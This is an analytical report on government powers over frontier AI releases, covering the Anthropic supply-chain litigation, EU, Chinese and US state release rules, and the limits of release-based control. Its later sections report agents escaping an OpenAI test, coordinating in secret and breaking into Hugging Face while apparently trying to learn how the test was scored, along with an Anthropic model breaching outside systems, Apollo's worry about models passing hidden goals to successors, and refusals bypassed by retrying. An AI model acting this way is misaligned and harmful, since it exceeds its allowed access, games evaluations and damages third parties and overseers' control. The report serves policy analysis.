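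The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and held that the law before it did not require hostile intent by Anthropic. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during combat could cost lives. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required hostile intent.

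According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, both cases rested on the same record. Lin had interpreted it more favourably to Anthropic. The refusals she considered came from an ordinary commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

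On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no question of broad legal significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision appears to have been reported by early December.

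In the meantime, the Pentagon can still tell its contractors to stop using Claude in their work for it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that a law usually aimed at hostile or compromised suppliers could now apply to American companies whose restrictions hinder the government.

All this concerned use, meaning what a customer may do with a model it already has, whereas a dispute about release is over who may have the model. In February, officials wanted Anthropic to put fewer limits on Claude. In June, they wanted it to give Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to fewer people. The designation did not stop Anthropic from launching either model, and overturning it would not affect the Commerce Department's export powers. It affects releases mainly indirectly, by giving other developers a reason to expect trouble if they refuse a request.

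### The price of refusing

Suppose officials ask Larkfield, the invented developer, to hold back a model for 14 days. The figures here are also invented. Each day of delay costs Larkfield $10 million, so agreeing costs $140 million. If it refuses and officials retaliate, they cancel contracts worth $200 million and force it to withdraw the model for 18 days, which costs another $180 million. If they don't retaliate, refusing costs it nothing.

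On average, refusing costs Larkfield $380 million times the chance of retaliation. Agreeing costs $140 million, so it is cheaper when that chance is above 140/380, or about 37%. Larkfield may therefore agree even if it thinks officials probably won't retaliate. Without the government contracts, the threshold would be 140/180, or about 78%, so the contracts make Larkfield much easier to pressure, even if they are unrelated to the new model.

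Larkfield has to estimate *p* from how officials have behaved before. Suppose it thinks a tolerant administration would retaliate against 10% of refusals and a punitive one against 80%. It initially puts the chance that this administration is punitive at 20%, so *p* is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 24%, and it would refuse.

Then a rival refuses a request, and officials force the rival to withdraw its model. This is much more likely under a punitive administration, so by Bayes' rule the chance that Larkfield faces one rises to 0.16/0.24, or 67%. Larkfield's estimate of *p* rises to 57%, and it now agrees to requests even if nobody has threatened it.

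| What Larkfield has seen | Estimated chance of retaliation | Average cost of refusing | Cost of agreeing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals yet | 24% | $91 million | $140 million | Refuse |
| One rival refused and officials retaliated | 57% | $215 million | $140 million | Agree |
| A second rival then refused and nothing happened | 32% | $120 million | $140 million | Refuse |

The case in the last row may never occur. Once the estimate is 57%, other developers with similar costs and beliefs will also agree, so nobody learns whether officials would still retaliate against a refusal. A single order can therefore keep companies compliant long after the government has lost interest in punishing anyone.

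The real order against Anthropic is weaker evidence than the order in the example. Officials acted after a reported jailbreak. If a tolerant administration would have done the same, OpenAI could learn little from the order about the risk of refusing a delay. OpenAI would have had more reason to worry if it believed David Sacks's claim that Anthropic had first refused to fix or withdraw the model.

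A company can also have innocent reasons to agree, so the agreement alone doesn't show that it acted out of fear. It may share the officials' concern about a model's hacking abilities, suspect that they know about a threat it has not seen, or want more time for testing. If Larkfield would have spent seven of the 14 days on tests anyway, agreeing costs only $70 million and the threshold falls to about 18%.

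OpenAI probably had mixed motives. In August it paused some of its own work on Astra although no law required it to, so it does sometimes choose caution. But Sam Altman's public complaint about the limited preview of GPT-5.6 suggests the company didn't think this delay was necessary.

### Persuasion and coercion

American officials may argue for what they want, but the First Amendment forbids them to suppress speech by threatening people. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and it gave the lists to the police. The Supreme Court ruled that these "thinly veiled threats" amounted to unlawful censorship.

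The Court applied the same principle in National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers and banks to stop doing business with it. She allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously held that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment.

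Lower courts often consider an official's tone and power, whether the official mentioned consequences, and whether the listener took the message as a threat. The public evidence on these factors is mixed for GPT-5.6. The government had just shown that it could force a model offline, and Altman's memo to staff suggests that he did not feel free to ignore the request. But there are no public reports that an official threatened OpenAI or mentioned a penalty, and a court would want to see the private messages.

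Even clear threats might not be enough, because both precedents protect speech and a model release may not count as speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) suggests that language models are "in a sense built out of expression", but takes no position on whether a claim based on that idea would succeed. The government could also say it was worried about what GPT-5.6 could do to other people's computers, not about the opinions it expressed. The precedents would fit much better if officials delayed a model because its answers criticised the president.

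The Pentagon dispute is closer to these precedents because Amodei had criticised the government in public. Lin cited Vullo when she rejected the argument that a contract dispute could not involve protected speech. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the refusal itself had prompted the designation, and on that view the First Amendment did not help Anthropic. A developer that quietly refuses a request to delay a release could have an even weaker First Amendment claim, because it would have no public criticism to point to. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

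Someone other than the developer might sue. The publishers brought the Bantam Books case after a distributor had given in, and the NRA sued over pressure on other companies. Customers waiting for a delayed model could also sue, but they would have to prove that officials caused the delay. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the Supreme Court turned away social media users who could not show that government pressure had caused the platforms to remove their posts.

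### What companies have on their side

Anthropic's strongest leverage was that the government still wanted its models. The military used them to support operations in the Iran war even after the contract talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April, while the administration was defending the designation in court, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos. A company has less leverage when a rival can supply something similar. In February, Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns.

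Technical expertise helped Anthropic in court but did not settle the matter. Michael had warned in a memo that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government dropped that claim after Anthropic's technical staff explained that the company could not reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. But for the D.C. Circuit, it was enough that Anthropic had trained Claude and might later update it.

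A lawsuit can bring relief quickly. Anthropic sued on 9 March and had a preliminary injunction from Lin by 26 March. Trade associations and employees of other AI companies filed briefs supporting it, which made it harder to portray the dispute as one company's grievance. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The court was reluctant to make the military keep "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a war, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. In October, Anthropic warned prospective investors that the litigation could damage its reputation whatever the outcome.

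Companies can also try to change the law. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic was spending $1.1 million a month on lobbying by late 2025 and gave $20 million to a political group that favours stricter AI oversight. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require officials who wanted to block a model to present evidence to a judge. They would have to show an imminent and foreseeable risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do $1 billion in damage. Lau and colleagues report that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the leading House bill, and that Anthropic then agreed to reconsider the thresholds.

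Lobbying can also make enemies. Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its own interest, months before he defended the export controls against the company. Refusing publicly carries a similar risk. Amodei's statement in February put his case before voters and other companies, but Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for its public criticism. A private refusal might have provoked less anger, but fewer people would have known about it or come to the company's defence.

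## Release powers written into law in the EU, China and US states

When the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, OpenAI had to guess the consequences of refusing. Written law removes some of that guesswork, because a developer can find out in advance who may object to a release, on what grounds and with what penalty. The EU, China and several American states have such laws, but only China's routinely make a developer wait for officials before the public can use a model. The European Commission's main powers begin once a model is on the market. The state laws mostly require developers to publish documents and report accidents, and none of the main ones appears to let an official stop a release.

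### How the EU classifies a model

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a danger of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples, including chemical and nuclear incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

A model falls into this group if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Since capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer can estimate this number by multiplying six by the number of weights and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Suppose Larkfield trains a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. That takes about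 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but well below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires Larkfield to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the two weeks can begin before the model is finished. Larkfield may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, Larkfield can ask for a reassessment after six months.

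The Commission can also designate a smaller model. It may consider the model's tested capabilities, its number of users and the tools it can operate, among other things. A panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Commission to a model it has missed.

A developer whose model is in this group must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Most of the relevant developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to do this. Under the code, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time the model goes on the market. Neither the notification nor the report is a request for approval, so Larkfield can release its model the same day it sends the report, without waiting for the AI Office to read it.

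### What the Commission can do

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It alone enforces this part of the Act, through the AI Office. The Commission describes informal compliance talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If the talks fail, it can demand documents, examine the model, request changes and impose fines.

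Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the detailed examination rules, which took effect on 10 August. The Commission may ask for the source code, the weights, the machines that run the model and the same level of access as the developer's own staff. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the examiners did. Otherwise, the developer could learn which dangerous abilities the examiners were looking for and prepare the model for the next test.

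The Commission can hire outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider contracts they have had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether the objection is good enough.

If the developer has broken the rules or an examination raises serious concern, the Commission can ask it to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Such a request is firmer than the one the White House made to OpenAI, because the Act lets the Commission fine a company that ignores it. The developer can sometimes avoid a dispute by offering its own safeguards, which the Commission may then make binding.

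The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so if Larkfield turned over €5 billion, it could owe up to €150 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to answer. The company can appeal the fine to the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. An appeal does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision, so a company that wants to keep selling a model in the meantime must ask the court separately for a suspension.

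This mostly happens after release. The nearest thing to a power to block a release is the August rules' paragraph on interim measures, which are temporary orders made before an investigation is complete. In an urgent case with a risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission may prevent a developer from making a model available on the European market. It needs only a provisional finding that the developer has broken the Act. The Commission's consultation draft already included this power, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

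This power would work best against a model that Europeans already use. Before a model is released, the Commission must find a rule that the developer has already broken, but most of the rules apply to models on the market. The Commission could more easily act against a developer that had failed to send the two-week notification than against one that had sent it and was about to release a dangerous model.

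A company could also dispute whether the power is valid. The rules are in an implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted to fill in details of the AI Act. Its subject, according to the opening article, is arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for cases that may end in a fine. A court might find that a ban on release goes beyond filling in details. The Commission could answer that a fine years later would be useless in an emergency. It does not appear to have used the power yet, so no court has had to decide the question.

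### The escaped agents

The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information soon after its powers began. It asked more than 30 developers about security and copyright, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

The harder cases concern escapes from testing, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 14 October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed, without naming the companies, that the AI Office had started to enforce the rules and had asked about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor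 the use of their models.

The companies' answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the answers.

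It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market (IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*), and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the official and predicts a legal fight over this broad reading.

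The official's argument has a weakness, because the Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it in the course of business, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers is not being supplied to that company. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would be especially strong if the agents ran on a model that the company was already selling in Europe. If they ran on an unreleased model, the company could still invoke the exemption.

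The answer affects release decisions because it determines how early the Commission can step in. If the Commission wins, it can question a developer about a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. Otherwise, it has to wait until the model is on sale or hope the developer will talk.

The Commission also needs enough capable staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. That is a small team to deal with more than 30 developers, even though only some of them build models with systemic risk. The expert panel can help, and it held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October. Politics may also slow the Commission, since President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both American.

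### China's filing system

Chinese law regulates AI services more than the models behind them. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

Article 17 of the Measures also requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The phrase comes from earlier internet rules and covers services that could spread opinions or help people to organise, which in practice includes public chatbots. The main authority is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

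A provider applies through the CAC's office in its province. It submits its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and a report on its own security tests. The provincial office reviews the application and may test the model before passing the papers to the national office.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document listing 31 risks. Most concern what a model might write, such as incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination and breaches of other people's rights. The provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. Testers check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

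These criteria are clearer than anything the White House has published, but a model could meet all of them and still be extremely good at finding flaws in banking software.

The procedure is formally a filing, which Chinese law distinguishes from a licence. The 2022 rules on algorithms, to which Article 17 refers, let a provider file up to ten working days after its service opens. The authorities then have 30 working days to accept a complete filing or explain what is missing.

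In practice, officials review public generative services before launch. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had limited its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users since March 2023. It opened the chatbot to everyone on 31 August, once the authorities had cleared it, and several other companies launched theirs the same day. A provider that opens without completing the filing risks an order to suspend its service, so for a public chatbot the filing works much like a licence.

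If a company builds its service on a model that has already been through the process, it can register with the provincial office instead of making a full filing. This is usually easier, and it means one approval can support many services.

Open-weight models fit this system badly because the Measures contain no separate filing for putting weights online, and a download page is not obviously a generative service. A Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights and also runs a chatbot has to file for the chatbot, and any other company that hosts those weights for the Chinese public has to file or register. Regulators can therefore control how most people in China use the model, but the Measures give them no way to retrieve it from servers abroad. They may still be able to stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, since the state has other laws and a good deal of informal influence.

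The Measures leave most penalties to other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data protection. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning, order the provider to fix the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The CAC can have Chinese networks block a foreign service that breaks the rules. Under ordinary Chinese administrative law, a company can challenge a penalty by asking for an official review or going to court. These options are less useful to a company whose application is delayed, because it has no decision to challenge and will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

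### What the American state laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk. They can publish the report before they release the model or at the same time.

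The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. California may therefore learn of a danger in a model before the public gets it, but the law gives officials no power to delay the release. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

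SB 53 does make the company's own promises harder to break. Suppose Larkfield's framework rules out releasing a model with strong hacking abilities until certain safeguards are in place. If Larkfield releases one without them, California's attorney general can sue it for breaking its framework. But Larkfield may change its framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also small, at no more than $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, each day of delay cost Larkfield $10 million, so delaying release by one day would cost more than the largest fine for a violation.

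New York came closer to limiting release. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts could have enforced the ban, though the state would still not have approved models one by one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

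The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, is similar at its core but also requires a third-party evaluation. California and New York both considered this requirement and dropped it. CSIS reports that it met fierce opposition in New York, and that California legislators added it in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Both states now only ask developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. An unfavourable evaluation in Illinois would embarrass a developer and could help someone who later sued it, but CSIS classes the law as light-touch and describes no state power to block a release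 because of a poor evaluation.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Lau and colleagues report that these laws set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The laws cover who may call themselves a qualified checker but don't guarantee the quality of the checking. Neither law sets up a system for approving models, although a future law could build on them by requiring a certified evaluator's agreement before release.

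State laws also define catastrophe more narrowly than the EU does. CSIS found that the current bills set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, whereas the EU also counts disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and harm to the environment. A model that let criminals shut down one hospital for a week might well fall below the states' threshold.

### Florida's request to a court

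A state with no frontier AI statute can still try to stop a developer through older laws. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, after prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. The suit relies on the state's consumer-protection law, on public nuisance (an old legal claim against conduct that harms the public) and on OpenAI's duty of care to its customers, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

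On 28 September Uthmeier went much further, filing a 39-page motion that asked the court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval (WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026)). He also asked that OpenAI stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. In the motion, he cited recent statements by Altman and other technology leaders that governments needed to act on safety, and told OpenAI that Florida was "answering your cry for help".

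If the court agreed, OpenAI would need permission to build models as well as to release them. That requirement would be stricter than anything in the EU or China, and it would apply only to OpenAI. The order would also affect people outside Florida, because a model that OpenAI was not allowed to develop would be unavailable everywhere.

That breadth is one reason to doubt that Florida will get what it asked for. Courts usually try to fit a temporary order to the harm the plaintiff has shown. Florida's original complaint was about how ChatGPT treats its users, especially children, and a judge could address that by restricting the existing product in Florida. The Hugging Face attack, which the motion also cites, is more relevant to new models, but it targeted a company and did not injure Florida's consumers. OpenAI can also point out that it paused training of its most capable models three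 days before the motion.

Florida won a procedural point in September, when a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). A Florida judge will therefore decide the motion, and no ruling on it appears to have been reported by early December.

### The federal effort to override state law

The Trump administration would prefer that states not regulate AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. In December, an executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states that have them. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* quotes the order as calling for a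 "minimally burdensome national standard—not 50 discordant state ones".

Congress can override a state law by passing a statute, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, but the president cannot cancel one by executive order. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for an overriding statute, but the bills are still pending. Until Congress passes one, the task force has to defeat state laws in court one at a time. It could argue, for example, that a state is regulating business outside its borders or forcing companies to publish statements against their will.

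States have kept passing AI laws despite the threat. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the executive order, and the Illinois law and California's two laws on evaluators came later. Florida's Republican leaders are also defying a Republican president, which makes it harder to present the conflict as partisan.

If Congress overrode the three main state laws, developers would be free of some paperwork, fines and, in Illinois, an outside evaluation, but they would be no freer to release a model, because those laws do not stop them now. Florida's case rests on general consumer law, so its survival would depend on whether Congress overrode only laws written for AI or every state claim against an AI developer.

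### The three systems compared

| | European Union | China | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | A generative AI service for the mainland public that could influence or mobilise opinion | A very large model; above 10²⁶ training operations in California |
| What the developer submits | Notification within two weeks; risk report by market entry | Security assessment and filing papers, in practice before launch | Safety framework; model report by release; incident reports; outside evaluation in Illinois |
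| Who decides on release | Developer | CAC, for public services | Developer |
| Can officials block a release? | Only by urgent interim order, on a provisional finding of a breach | Yes, by not accepting the filing | No such power apparent in these laws |
| Can they reverse one? | Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | CAC can have a service suspended or a foreign one blocked | No such power apparent in these laws |
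| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Depends on which other law the provider broke | $1 million per violation in California; $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| Appeal | EU courts | Official review or administrative court | State courts |
| Published weights | Same duties if the model poses systemic risk | No separate filing for a download; public hosting needs one | Same duties as for a hosted model in California |

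## What release decisions do not control

Most of the powers described so far take effect when a developer releases a model, or soon afterwards. They have little effect on a model that stays inside the company, or one whose weights are already public. A government also has little control over the models that developers in other countries release.

### Models that never leave the company

On 8 July 2026, US officials cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The same day, agents in one of OpenAI's security tests got onto the internet without permission, and by 11 July they were breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).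 OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but that the incident did not affect OpenAI customers' data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that a research model the company never intended to release drove most of the attack. A review tied to release would therefore have missed that model.

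GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI was launching that week, also took part. OpenAI had switched off some of the model's safeguards for the test to measure its full abilities. The company believes the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, the version inside the company was more dangerous than the release version, which had worried officials for two weeks.

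A rule that requires more testing before release also creates more opportunities for an accident like this one, because the tests are themselves a form of internal use, often with safeguards off.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. A monitoring alert on 27 June led to an investigation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. An official with power only over releases would have had no particular reason to hear about any of them.

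Developers also use unreleased models to do AI research. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued for more oversight of this work in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). It argued that a company whose best model can speed up research has a commercial incentive to use it on its own research first. That research produces a better model, which speeds up the next round. Several rounds could pass before outsiders saw any results.

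Apollo worried that a model with hidden goals might use its role in the research to pass those goals on to its successors, and that the company might gain enormous economic or political power while its public products still looked ordinary. Apollo wanted companies to extend their safety frameworks to internal use, limit who could use a model and for what, and tell selected outsiders, including governments, what they were doing.

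The Hugging Face attack supports part of this argument, because it showed that an unreleased model can cause harm outside the company that developed it. It is weaker evidence for Apollo's larger fears, because METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored, which is very different from planning to influence future models. But the scale of the work makes oversight difficult. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that began on 8 July, so even a diligent supervisor would have had to rely on software to watch most of them.

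### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer cannot take back the weights it has published. Nor can it watch for misuse or improve a filter when someone gets round it, because people can run their copies on private machines that nobody monitors, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models.)

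Someone with a model's weights can often reverse the training that taught it to refuse harmful requests, so safeguards inside the model do not reliably prevent misuse. Sometimes repeating the request is enough. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

The same permanence helps honest users, who can keep their data private and need not worry that a supplier will change or discontinue the model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same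 article, calls this overstated because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

For an open-weight model, publication is therefore the developer's last chance to protect everyone. Z.ai made some use of that chance in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's announcement that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, make organisations register to use their most capable hacking models, a restriction that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes as permanent.

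The US government's voluntary review exempts open-source models, according to the leak to Axios that The Blaze retold. The Next Web writes only that the framework "reportedly" does not cover open-source models "so far". Both accounts may come from the same leak. The order does not mention how a developer distributes a covered model. It is also unclear whether "open-source" in the leak includes models whose weights are public but whose training data is not.

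If open-weight models really are exempt, officials review the models that a developer can still fix after release and skip the ones it can't. One defence of the exemption is that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so officials will usually have studied similar abilities already. That helps them prepare, but the open-weight model lacks the closed one's filters and has no company that can ban its users. A more practical defence is that Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models and were never likely to volunteer them to the National Security Agency, but this doesn't explain why an American developer about to publish its weights should be exempt.

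### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure how far a model trails the frontier by finding the older frontier model it matches and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. It compared the models using an index that combines many tests of general ability.

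For hacking, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older.

The gap may not have kept narrowing. In October Epoch found that GLM-5.3, by then the top open-weight model on its hacking index, was 6 to 7 months behind (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their figures don't establish a trend. AISI had also warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

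Most of these figures are also the best available guide to China, because GLM and DeepSeek are Chinese. A strong Chinese model that its developer kept private would not appear in them.

A model only a few months behind the leaders can be much less capable. In July AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software. It scored 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models with their safeguards off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. Public benchmarks may also make open models look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private tests and found that the public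 ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two.

### What a month costs

If a government review delays a closed American model by 30 days and followers keep to their own schedules, a four-month lead shrinks by a quarter and a seven-month lead by about 14%. GPT-5.6's actual delay was shorter, at 13 days.

| Measured lag | Length | Share lost to a 30-day delay | Share lost to a 13-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
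| General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 25% | 11% |
| Hacking, AISI's range (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | 14 to 25% | 6 to 11% |
| Hacking, October (Barry) | 6 to 7 months | 14 to 17% | 6 to 7% |

The loss these percentages describe does not grow with every model. Suppose Larkfield releases a model every three months and a rival matches each one four months later. If a review delays every release by a month, Larkfield's models still come out three months apart, but its public lead falls from four months to three and stays there. Unless the leaked account of limits on employees is right, Larkfield's researchers can keep using the new model during the review, so its private lead need not shrink.

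The assumption that followers keep to their own schedules may also be wrong. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had built GLM-5.2 partly by distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They have not proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). But a developer that learns from American models has to wait for their release. If followers depended completely on copying, a month's delay in a release would delay them by a month too and leave the lead unchanged.

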